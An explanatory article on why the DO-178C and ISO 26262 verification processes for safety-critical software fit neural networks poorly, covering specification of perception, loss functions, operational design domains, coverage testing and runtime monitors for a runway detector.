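# Why requirements-based verification breaks down for neural networks

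## How safety-critical software is normally verified, and what a neural network changes

Software is safety-critical when a fault in it can hurt people, as in flight controls, collision avoidance or emergency braking. Aircraft and car makers justify relying on such software mainly through requirements-based verification. They write down what the software must do, then test, review and analyse it against those requirements, and check that it contains nothing the requirements don't call for. Two standards govern most of this work. DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, covers aircraft software and is numbered ED-12C in Europe. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its Part 6 deals with software.

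A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks do well at some tasks for which nobody has written a satisfactory program by hand, such as recognising a pedestrian or debris on a runway. The committees behind both standards had conventional programs in mind. For a network, some of the required steps are impossible, and others are so easy that completing them proves little.

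### From a hazard to a line of code

The verification chain runs from a hazard to a safety requirement on the whole system, then to high-level requirements on the software, low-level requirements, code, tests, and finally an analysis of what the tests covered. An invented example simple enough to trace through every step is a horn that sounds if an airliner gets low with its wheels still up.

The work starts outside the software, with a system safety assessment. An FAA rule in the Federal Register (2024) defines this as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of an aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. Here the hazard is a landing with the gear up, and the safety requirement is that the aircraft warn the crew in time. The assessors also have to consider failures of the warning horn, which might stay silent when it should sound or sound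 when it should not. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function.

A high-level requirement states what the software must do to meet its share of the system's requirements. For the horn, the requirement is that when the radio altitude is valid and below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down, the software shall switch on the warning within half a second. Reviewers compare this with the system requirement it is meant to meet. Their review is evidence that the software team is about to build what the system requires.

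A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from it without further information. For the horn: every tenth of a second, check the conditions; count consecutive readings that meet them; switch the warning on when the count reaches three; reset the count when a reading fails. The designer added the count of three so that one noisy reading would not set off the horn. Nothing higher up asked for it, which makes it a derived requirement, and DO-178C obliges the developer to report it to the safety assessors, since it delays the warning. The code then follows almost word for word:

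```
if (alt_valid && alt_ft < 500 && !gear_locked)
    count = count + 1;
else
    count = 0;
warn = (count >= 3);
```

Traceability is the recorded link, in both directions, between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to check that every requirement has code and tests, and from code back to requirements to see why each line exists.

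Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They would try 501, 500 and 499 feet with the gear up, 499 feet with the gear locked, two low readings followed by a high one, and an altitude flagged as invalid. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, treats passing tests as evidence that the software satisfies its requirements and that dangerous errors are gone. Evidence of how thorough the tests were comes from structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's structure they exercised. Suppose a programmer had left in a branch that mutes the horn during ground maintenance. No requirement mentions it, so no test enters it, and the coverage report shows a branch that never ran. Someone must then add the missing requirement, add the missing test, or delete the code. At the highest grade of rigour the measure is MC/DC, which also requires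 tests showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

All of this is evidence that the software is correct, which is different from being safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and found that it connects the two by assuming that if the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. The horn shows why that condition matters. When the radio altimeter fails, the code above does not sound the horn. This is correct because the requirement covers only valid readings, but the safety assessment must determine whether silence is acceptable. Holloway and Graydon point out that bad requirements can pass through the whole process and be implemented correctly.

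Real projects are larger but follow the same steps. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, took a drone's collision avoidance software through requirements, design and code, but not full integration. They had 16 high-level and 32 low-level requirements to review. Before writing any code, they modelled the high-level requirements in a logic tool and found a scenario in which the system identified a threat but did not manoeuvre. The requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, so they rewrote it and added two derived requirements to define the conditions.

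Under ISO 26262, engineers derive safety goals from a hazard analysis, and safety requirements from those goals. They then refine the requirements into a software architecture and a design for each unit before anyone writes code. Testing goes back up through the same levels, which is why the process is drawn as a V. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the descending side of the V assumes that somebody can fully specify the component's behaviour and verify each refinement against its specification. They note that aerospace practice makes the same assumption.

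### Grades of rigour in place of a failure rate

The chain never produces a figure for how often the software will fail. Engineers can estimate one for a pump or a sensor because parts wear out or break at random, and large numbers of them in service supply the statistics. Engineers then combine the rates into a probability for the system. By contrast, if the programmer had made a design error by typing 50 for 500, the horn would stay silent at 300 feet on every aircraft, new or old, every time. Engineers call such failures systematic because the same input, with the software in the same internal state, always triggers them. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, and the aerospace industry relies instead on development processes with specific activities for finding and removing them.

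One could still ask how often flights encounter the triggering input and treat the answer as a kind of failure rate, but that rate would have to be extremely low. Guidance for large aircraft puts the tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby gives one derivation, based on a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each condition may have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to occur in the life of the fleet. Showing by testing alone that a condition meets this target would take something like a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years on a single test rig.

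The standards require more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. In aviation, the safety assessment assigns each piece of software a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives (results the developer must demonstrate) apply, and how many of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

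| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: reduced margin, much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight effect on margin or workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

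The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which introduces low-level requirements. The standard adds only two objectives between Level B and Level A, and in Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction every difference between those two levels concerns confidence in the evidence.

Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), and the letters run the other way, with ASIL A the lowest and ASIL D the highest. A further category, QM, covers items that need only ordinary quality management. Analysts set the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The level assigned to a hazard also applies to its safety goal and to every requirement derived from that goal. Part 6 lists methods in tables and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in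 the edition before the 2018 revision. In that edition, independent parallel redundancy had no recommendation at ASIL A or B, was recommended at C and was highly recommended at D.

Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby, writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, calls this a conundrum and offers a way through it. Software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs, and an assessor can hold a degree of belief that it is. Then, for a randomly chosen demand on the software,

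P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect).

Nuclear regulators take P(imperfect) to be 1 and rely on random testing to bring P(failure | imperfect) below, typically, one in a thousand. Aviation treats imperfect software as certain to fail and relies entirely on making P(imperfect) small. Rushby doubts that the process delivers anything near 10⁻⁹ by itself, and suggests that Level A may secure a P(imperfect) of only about one in ten thousand. This is a rough inference from incident reports and the heavy system testing that aircraft undergo anyway. Salay and colleagues observe that a trained model typically has some error rate and must be assumed to fail periodically. P(imperfect) is therefore 1 for such a model, and the aviation approach cannot work unless the surrounding system can tolerate the mistakes.

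Conventional software still has a good safety record. Holloway wrote in 2012 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, and that ground proximity warning systems had nearly eliminated crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into terrain. Rushby adds that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, in 2018 and 2019, and broadly fit that pattern, because the flight control software acted on a faulty sensor reading much as its specification called for. It is harder to say how much credit the standards deserve. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, conclude that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work.

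*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the notice in which the European regulator EASA recognises DO-178C, allows an applicant to choose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. But for many of DO-178C's objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason in the standard or its supporting document. An applicant whose new technology cannot meet an objective as written must therefore work out the objective's purpose before arguing that another method achieves it.

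### A network with six weights

Suppose an engineer wanted to replace the horn's fixed 500-foot rule with a learned one that also takes account of how fast the aircraft is descending. A very small network for the job has two inputs, the altitude *a* in thousands of feet and the descent rate *s* in thousands of feet per minute. It has two intermediate units, or neurons, and one output *y*. Each connection carries a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. With arbitrary starting weights the network is:

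h₁ = ReLU(1.0·s − 1.0·a)
h₂ = ReLU(−1.0·s + 2.0·a)
y = 0.5·h₁ + 0.8·h₂

The activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. For an aircraft at 500 feet descending at 1,500 feet per minute, *a* is 0.5 and *s* is 1.5. The first neuron gives 1.0. The sum in the second neuron is −0.5, so that neuron gives 0, and the network's output is 0.5.

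Training needs examples labelled with answers. In this example, an expert has labelled the descent 1, for "warn". A loss function measures how far the output is from the label; a common one squares the difference, which here gives (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, the output weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6, and the two weights feeding the first neuron become 1.075 and −0.975. The other three weights don't change, because their neuron contributed nothing to the output. The output for the same descent is now 0.675, and the loss has fallen to about 0.106. In practice, training repeats this over thousands or millions of examples, and the networks have far more weights and usually an adjustable constant, called a bias, in each sum.

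Training produces a trained model, which consists of the architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections) and the final weights. Running the model on new inputs is called inference.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes networks whose weights are frozen before the product enters service from online learning, which adjusts the weights during operation. A frozen network computes the same function on every flight. Its mistakes are systematic in the sense given above, since the same input on the same hardware produces the same wrong answer. A network that keeps learning can drift away from the version that was tested, and the paper excludes such systems because they add substantial further complexity. The discussion from here on covers frozen networks, which are the easier case.

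The inference code, the program that multiplies inputs by stored weights to compute the output, is short:

```
for each layer:
    x = weights[layer] * x
    if this is not the last layer:
        x = max(0, x)
```

A programmer can write requirements for these lines, trace them, test them and measure the coverage, much as for the horn. But the same lines would also run a network of the same type trained for a completely different task. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the typical implementation as having a very simple control flow, with the functional behaviour embedded in the arrays of weights. In the six-weight network, if the horn sounds whenever *y* exceeds 0.6, the descent at 1,500 feet per minute triggered no warning before the training step and a warning after it, although no line of the program had changed. The number 500 in the conventional code comes from a requirement, whereas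 the value −0.975 in the network comes from one labelled example and a step size of 0.1.

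## Why the required behaviour cannot be fully written down

A complete specification is a rule that gives the acceptable outputs for every permitted input. The horn's low-level requirements are complete in this sense because they determine whether the warning is on for any sequence of altitude readings and gear positions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) uses a stricter definition, in which a complete specification permits exactly one output for each input and a partial one may permit several. Under either definition, a tester can apply the rule to inputs that the designer never listed or thought of.

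A training set is a finite list of inputs, each with an answer, and it doesn't specify the answers for inputs in between. Suppose the learned horn has two labelled examples at 500 feet: a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, labelled "warn", and one at 300, labelled "don't warn". A network that starts warning at 400 feet per minute fits both, and so does one that starts at 1,400. More examples would narrow the choice, but more than one network would still fit. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues illustrated the danger with a straight line fitted to a few samples from a sine wave. They also pointed out that even thousands of hours of classified driving video cover a very small part of what a car may meet.

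### The argument that perception cannot be specified

Spanfelner and colleagues worked at the car supplier Bosch and the certification company TÜV SÜD, and their subject was driver assistance in general. Salay and colleagues took up their analysis in 2017 and applied it to machine learning. The combined argument runs as follows:

1. The V-model assumes a full specification of each component.
2. A car that moves among people has to perceive human categories such as "pedestrian".
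3. Necessary conditions (which every pedestrian meets) and sufficient conditions (which only pedestrians meet) capture such a category only in part.
4. The requirement on the perception component therefore stays incomplete, and engineers cannot verify the component against it as the standard expects.

The claim about the V-model is well supported. Spanfelner and colleagues observe that verification is possible only for inputs where the specification defines some output. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and found that about half of each group becomes unusable without a specification. In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues reached a similar view of the standard's fit with deep networks after workshops with Swedish automotive engineers. In aviation, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer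 note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intent of a learned function comes from training instead of "shall" statements, which complicates the usual cascade of requirements.

A complete specification can still be wrong, as Holloway and Graydon warned. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 German court case about an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced that acceleration, and the airbag fired and caused an accident, even though the software had met its specification. Engineers have no such rule, correct or incorrect, to check a learned component against.

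The premise about human categories is weaker, because a safety requirement may not need them. Salay and Czarnecki recommend checking this first. For example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" could be replaced with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. They think engineers could specify the obstacle requirement precisely and program it using radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They note that the substitution fails if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is the person. The substitution also makes the car brake for harmless things, which endangers the traffic behind.

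"Obstacle" may be no easier to define. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss a radar-based emergency brake that may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. Radar echoes don't correspond one to one with objects in the world, and the designers have only samples of how the two are related. This argument is stronger than one based on the vagueness of human categories, because the endless variety of physical scenes would remain a problem even if every category had a perfect definition.

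Salay and colleagues rely on a psychology review by Rouder and Ratcliff, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, for the claim that rules capture such categories only in part. The review covers experiments on whether people sort things by abstract rules or by comparison with remembered examples. The results supported neither theory exclusively, since participants used rules when the items were easy to confuse and examples when they were distinct. This fits the claim, but a finding about how people categorise doesn't show that nobody could write an adequate rule for "pedestrian", and trying to write one would be a better test.

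### Refining "pedestrian"

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out the requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that researchers built in a simulator. At the top, the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split this in two. The recognition component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away, and it shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. Below that come numbers:

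- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres;
- a position within 50 centimetres of the true one;
- at least ten images processed per second.

Some of these requirements are as firm as those for the horn. The developers checked the four-second figure against braking distances at different speeds, and anyone can measure the rate of ten images per second. But the requirements use the word "pedestrian" at every level without refining it. The 7% limit applies to a whole collection of images, so it allows either answer for any single image. The requirement to reject unfamiliar input uses the training data as the standard for what is familiar.

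Engineers can tie such numbers more closely to a hazard. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and a physical calculation shows that five more misses lead to a crash. A limit on consecutive misses derived this way has a justification that a general accuracy figure lacks, but it still presupposes that someone can tell a car from something else.

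A programmer asked to write the recogniser by hand would need one more level of detail. A dictionary might offer "a person going on foot", which leaves out someone in a wheelchair. Salay and Czarnecki try a description by parts: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Nearly everything that fits is a pedestrian, apart from the odd mannequin in a shop window. But the description misses the wheelchair user, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is hidden behind a van. In logical notation, for an image *I*, it becomes roughly:

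Leg(l₁) ∧ Leg(l₂) ∧ Arm(a₁) ∧ Arm(a₂) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l₁, l₂, a₁, a₂, t, h) ⇒ Pedestrian(*I*)

The formula is precise, but the programmer still cannot implement it, because the camera delivers a grid of brightness values and nothing so far defines which grids contain a leg. Legs may be in trousers, under a long coat or behind a pushchair. Replacing "leg" with "shin" and "foot" raises the same question, and replacing it with labelled pictures produces a training set again, so the designer cannot refine the requirement any further. The horn did not have this problem because the altimeter supplies a number, which the code compares with 500.

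Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. One way around it is to describe the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can match against an image. This works to some extent, but the best-known version, the deformable part model, still learns partly from examples.

Salay and colleagues accept that "identify pedestrians" can be a complete high-level requirement, clearly linked to the hazard. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the chain of requirements breaks at the step down to the software requirements. From that step on, the documents describe a general-purpose learning method, which becomes a pedestrian detector only through the tuning of its parameters. Spanfelner and colleagues proposed dropping the demand for full compliance by design, agreeing on an acceptable rate of safety-goal violations for the whole system, and showing by statistical testing that the system meets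 it.

### What partial requirements recover

A partial rule can still be useful. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and the 2018 report lowers this to eight. Either version applies to every possible image, which no training set covers. Engineers can use the rule to find bad labels, to filter out false detections, or as a fallback that treats anything under eight feet as a pedestrian when the network's confidence is low. Salay and Czarnecki add invariants, which are changes to the input that should not change the network's output. For example, the network should still classify a pedestrian as a pedestrian after the image is shifted one pixel to the right or snow is added to the scene.

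These rules exclude much less than they seem to. A program that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies the height rule, since it never reports a pedestrian over nine feet tall, and it satisfies every invariant too. Only a sufficient condition would catch it, and the difficulty with "leg" arose in trying to write one. Plausible partial rules can also be false. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, in which a detector ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the walking pedestrians in its training data. An engineer who wrote "pedestrians move at walking pace" would put the same mistake into a requirement.

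Engineers can also write requirements on the data. Salay and Czarnecki ask for a data set that covers the range of inputs, with more examples where an error would do more harm. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) turns conditions of this kind into measurable slices of a data set. Its prototype recognises night scenes by average brightness and the share of dark pixels, and motion blur by a sharpness score. Counting these images requires no definition of a pedestrian. But the prototype finds distant pedestrians by the height of the box around each person, and dense crowds by the number of people detected. Those measurements need a label or a detector that has already found the people, so they still depend on the undefined word "pedestrian".

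Testing can show which data requirements are missing. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports 25 simulated runs in which a braking system detected both adults and children unreliably. When the experimenters isolated size, using five runs for each type of pedestrian in 50% fog, the system consistently missed the children and sometimes detected the adults late. The samples are too small to give a failure rate but large enough to justify a written requirement on child pedestrians.

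Aviation is moving in a similar direction. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes ED-324, EUROCAE's planned AI standard, as replacing completeness of requirements with completeness of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work. Requirements on data and conditions give reviewers something definite to check before training starts, but they do not determine the network's output for an image outside the dataset.

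A different approach bases the requirement on human eyesight. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the network's. They chose eight changes that could cause hazards on the road, including frost, blur, altered brightness and noise. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. For each change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image.

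To compare different kinds of damage they used a scale of visual change from 0 (nothing visibly worse) to almost 1. They then looked for the point on the scale where human performance dropped significantly. For frost, people's accuracy held up to 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those on the originals up to 0.91. That gives two requirements which a program can check automatically:

- up to a change of 0.84, the network's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images;
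- up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers as often as it does under the slightest changes.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. Some failed clearly, such as one whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Others failed because the test was severe. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, scored 99.5% on the original images and 99.1% with added noise. Given the scatter between samples, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, which would have put it above 100%.

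The method produces a requirement whose limits come from outside the network and its training data, without anyone having to define a car. But the requirement only forbids the network from performing worse after an image is changed. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that is right on one image in three both before and after the change, which satisfies the accuracy requirement. The thresholds are also specific to one task and one kind of image. On a set of much smaller images, the frost limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Applying the method to pedestrians would take new experiments, and these would still use artificial changes to existing photographs.

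### The loss function as the working specification

Training goes ahead whether or not anyone has completed the requirement, because the algorithm needs only examples and a loss function. With *n* examples, it looks for weights that make the average loss small:

(1/*n*) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the network's output for an input x, and y is the label. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the model's designer chooses the loss function L. This choice determines which errors the network will make when it cannot avoid them all.

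Suppose an image is unclear, and a fraction *p* of similar training images contain a pedestrian. If training assigns a loss of *w* to a missed pedestrian and 1 to a false alarm, answering "no" has an expected loss of *wp* and answering "yes" has one of 1 − *p*. The network should therefore report a pedestrian when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). Raising *w* from 1 to 9 in the training script lowers this threshold from one half to one tenth, which changes the required answer from "no" to "yes" for images with *p* between those values.

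The relative weight of missed pedestrians and false alarms in the loss function should come from the hazard analysis. SMIRK's developers judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard. They also judged that an attentive driver could still prevent that hazard by braking, but could do nothing if the car braked suddenly for a pedestrian who wasn't there. Weighting both errors equally makes this trade-off without anyone reviewing it. Averaging the loss over all examples makes other trade-offs in the same way. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the training set are children and each miss has a loss of 1, a network can miss every child and add only 0.02 to its average loss over those 1,000 examples.

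Developers can add terms to the loss that penalise breaches of a partial specification, as Salay and Czarnecki suggest. Such a penalty discourages breaches on the training examples but gives no guarantee for other inputs. Developers can also write *w* into a requirement and justify it from the hazard analysis, as they would justify the horn's 500 feet. But what the network counts as a pedestrian would still depend on the pictures and on whoever labelled them.

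## Stating the conditions under which the network must work

An engineer who cannot write a rule for a network's outputs can still describe the inputs it must handle by stating its operational design domain (ODD). For a pedestrian detector, the ODD might include daylight, rain up to a stated intensity and distances up to 80 metres. The developer claims that the network performs well enough under those conditions, makes no claim about others, and relies on the rest of the system to prevent the network from being used outside the ODD. The horn's code does something similar in one line, by checking that the altitude is valid before comparing it with 500.

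### From whole vehicles to single components

The concept of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces it to SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation. In J3016, the ODD is the set of conditions that a whole driving system or feature is designed for, such as weather, region and time of day, along with any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unmarked road. If the system cannot drive reliably there, it should refuse to engage or begin a safe fallback.

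A later standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions a vehicle may meet. Cappi and colleagues note that nobody can specify the target domain. The designer has to choose an ODD close to it and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD.

EASA borrowed the term "operational design domain" (ODD) from the car industry, but its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) uses it for the conditions of a single learned component and uses "operational domain" for those of the whole system. As Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the two industries therefore use one term for different concepts. The component needs its own description because engineers use it to choose training and test data, and a list of flight conditions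 is too coarse for that. A component's ODD may add parameters such as image brightness, contrast, and blur from camera vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's or, exceptionally, wider if that improves the model's performance.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines the ODD of a learned component as an abstract description of its input space. Under this definition, the ODD sets the boundary for verification. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA's guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this coverage. The guidance is still provisional, because EASA (2026) put a third issue out for comment until August 2026.

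### Deriving data requirements for a runway detector

Cappi and colleagues worked through the process for a camera system that locates the runway during a landing. They started with six parameters that fix the aircraft's position and tilt, and gave each a range:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
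| Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

These ranges define an approach cone, which describes the flight, but the network receives an image and draws a box around the runway. The researchers first defined the network's ODD as the infinite set of all images that a camera could capture during a landing, which they called unexploitable. They then used geometry to produce a better definition. Two standard matrices use the aircraft's position and tilt and the camera's focal length to predict where the runway's corners fall in the image. This converts ranges in degrees and miles into ranges of position, size and shape in pixels. There is no such formula for weather, so the researchers suggest translating it into brightness and contrast and justifying the translation.

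The requirements on the data follow from these ranges. The images must come from a suitable source, cover the domain (completeness), match the specified distribution of each parameter (representativeness) and carry accurate labels. Checking the images against these requirements showed that few had the runway filling a large area, which could bias the network when the aircraft is close to landing.

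The researchers restricted the ODD to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. A second generator later made this restriction unnecessary. Narrowing the domain in this way is legitimate if the system's designers accept it, but it improves the coverage figures without adding any images.

Setting a separate range for each parameter also allows combinations that make no sense. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha et al., 2026) revised the landing domain because sampling from the cone had produced unrealistic approaches. EASA's guidance allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, and sometimes the dependency follows from physics. Stefani and colleagues studied VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Any altitude difference in the range can still lead to a conflict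 when the aircraft are far from their closest approach, but only a small difference can when they are seconds away. Excluding impossible or harmless combinations reduced the number to check by roughly 60%. Where a dependency is merely statistical, Stefani and colleagues would drop unlikely combinations only if the regulator agreed.

### Counting combinations

One check EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into multidimensional boxes, and count the data points in each box. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks distributions before combinations because adding data to repair a distribution changes the mix of combinations.

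The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. VerticalCAS has only five variables, but four of them give 6,144,000 combinations when relative altitude is divided into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time remaining into 60. That is about three times the 1.97 million encounter states in the researchers' database.

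Pairwise testing, a form of combinatorial testing from conventional software, requires only that every pair of values from different parameters occur together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in all. One test covers 45 of these, so the tester needs at least 25 tests. That number is enough for up to six such parameters, but ten need somewhat more. Yes-or-no parameters need fewer tests. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives six tests that cover every pair of values among ten such parameters, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

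Suppose a detector handles low sun, wet roads and dark clothing, alone or in pairs, but fails when all three occur together. A pairwise test set may never include that case. Ten parameters with five values each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and a set of 40 tests covers at most 4,800 of them.

Experience with conventional systems suggests that failures requiring a combination of several conditions are rare. According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a single parameter value triggers 67% of failures on average, pairs bring the total to at most 93%, and three-way combinations to at most 98%. These percentages are plausible for code whose branches each test a few conditions. A neural network combines all its inputs to compute each output, so there is no similar reason to expect the same percentages.

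Pass rates also need careful interpretation. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes a combinatorial trial on an image detector and warns of errors in statistics calculated this way. A pairwise test set can give fog at midnight as much weight as a clear afternoon. Stefani and colleagues add that covering a combination of conditions is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. One image of a wet road at dusk represents an enormous number of others that fit the same description.

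### Conditions in words, inputs in pixels

A program can decide exactly whether a VerticalCAS input lies inside the domain, because the domain and the network use the same numbers. A camera network receives pixels, but its domain is written in words such as "rain", "glare" and "distance", so no exact test can decide whether an image lies inside it. A program that recognised light rain in an image would itself be a perception function, and its designers would have the same trouble specifying "light rain" as they had with "pedestrian". EASA accepts that some computer vision parameters must be defined by meaning, and asks experts to review them. Even if the experts agree on what counts as light rain, their review doesn't give the software a way to detect it.

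Other sensors can help with part of the domain. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors can show whether an aircraft is inside the approach cone, but not whether the lens is dirty.

Factors that nobody listed also vary. Cappi and colleagues note that a list of conditions could be infinite, depending on the level of detail. Two images with the same six parameter values may differ in the runway's surface, its tyre marks, or the snow and buildings around it. The researchers sort such features by whether a person would use them to recognise a runway, and treat reliance on irrelevant surroundings as a bias to remove. Reviewers can look for the listed features, but the network may be responding to an unlisted one.

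Even the measurable part of a domain needs checking against the data. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in their training set and reported that they spanned the whole approach cone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) checked the 12,212 synthetic training images from the same dataset and found only about 64% inside the cone.

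### Detecting inputs from outside the domain

A monitor can run alongside the network to detect when conditions have left the domain. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models that interpret images and text could do this by recognising 232 road features and conditions, using ten clear pictures of each. Recall, the share of the correct labels that a model found, reached 0.73. That leaves more than a quarter of the labels missed, which is too many for such a model to serve as the only monitor. The tested models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

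Dario and colleagues measured what monitors do for a small runway-detection network on 2,212 synthetic images. Their domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and tilt against the approach cone. A distribution monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation, pixel variety or number of edges is extreme by the standard of the training images. A model monitor looks at the network's internal values and rejects those unlike the values that accompanied correct detections. All figures except those in the last column are shares of all images:

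| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Together the monitors catch about half the errors, but they discard 41% of the images, and the error rate on the remainder falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Leaving the approach cone was a poor predictor of error, since the network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside it and 20% of those inside. The overall error rate reflects a small network and a strict standard for placing the box, so a finished product should do better. Dario and colleagues still judge that the monitors reject too many good results for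 use in safety-critical systems.

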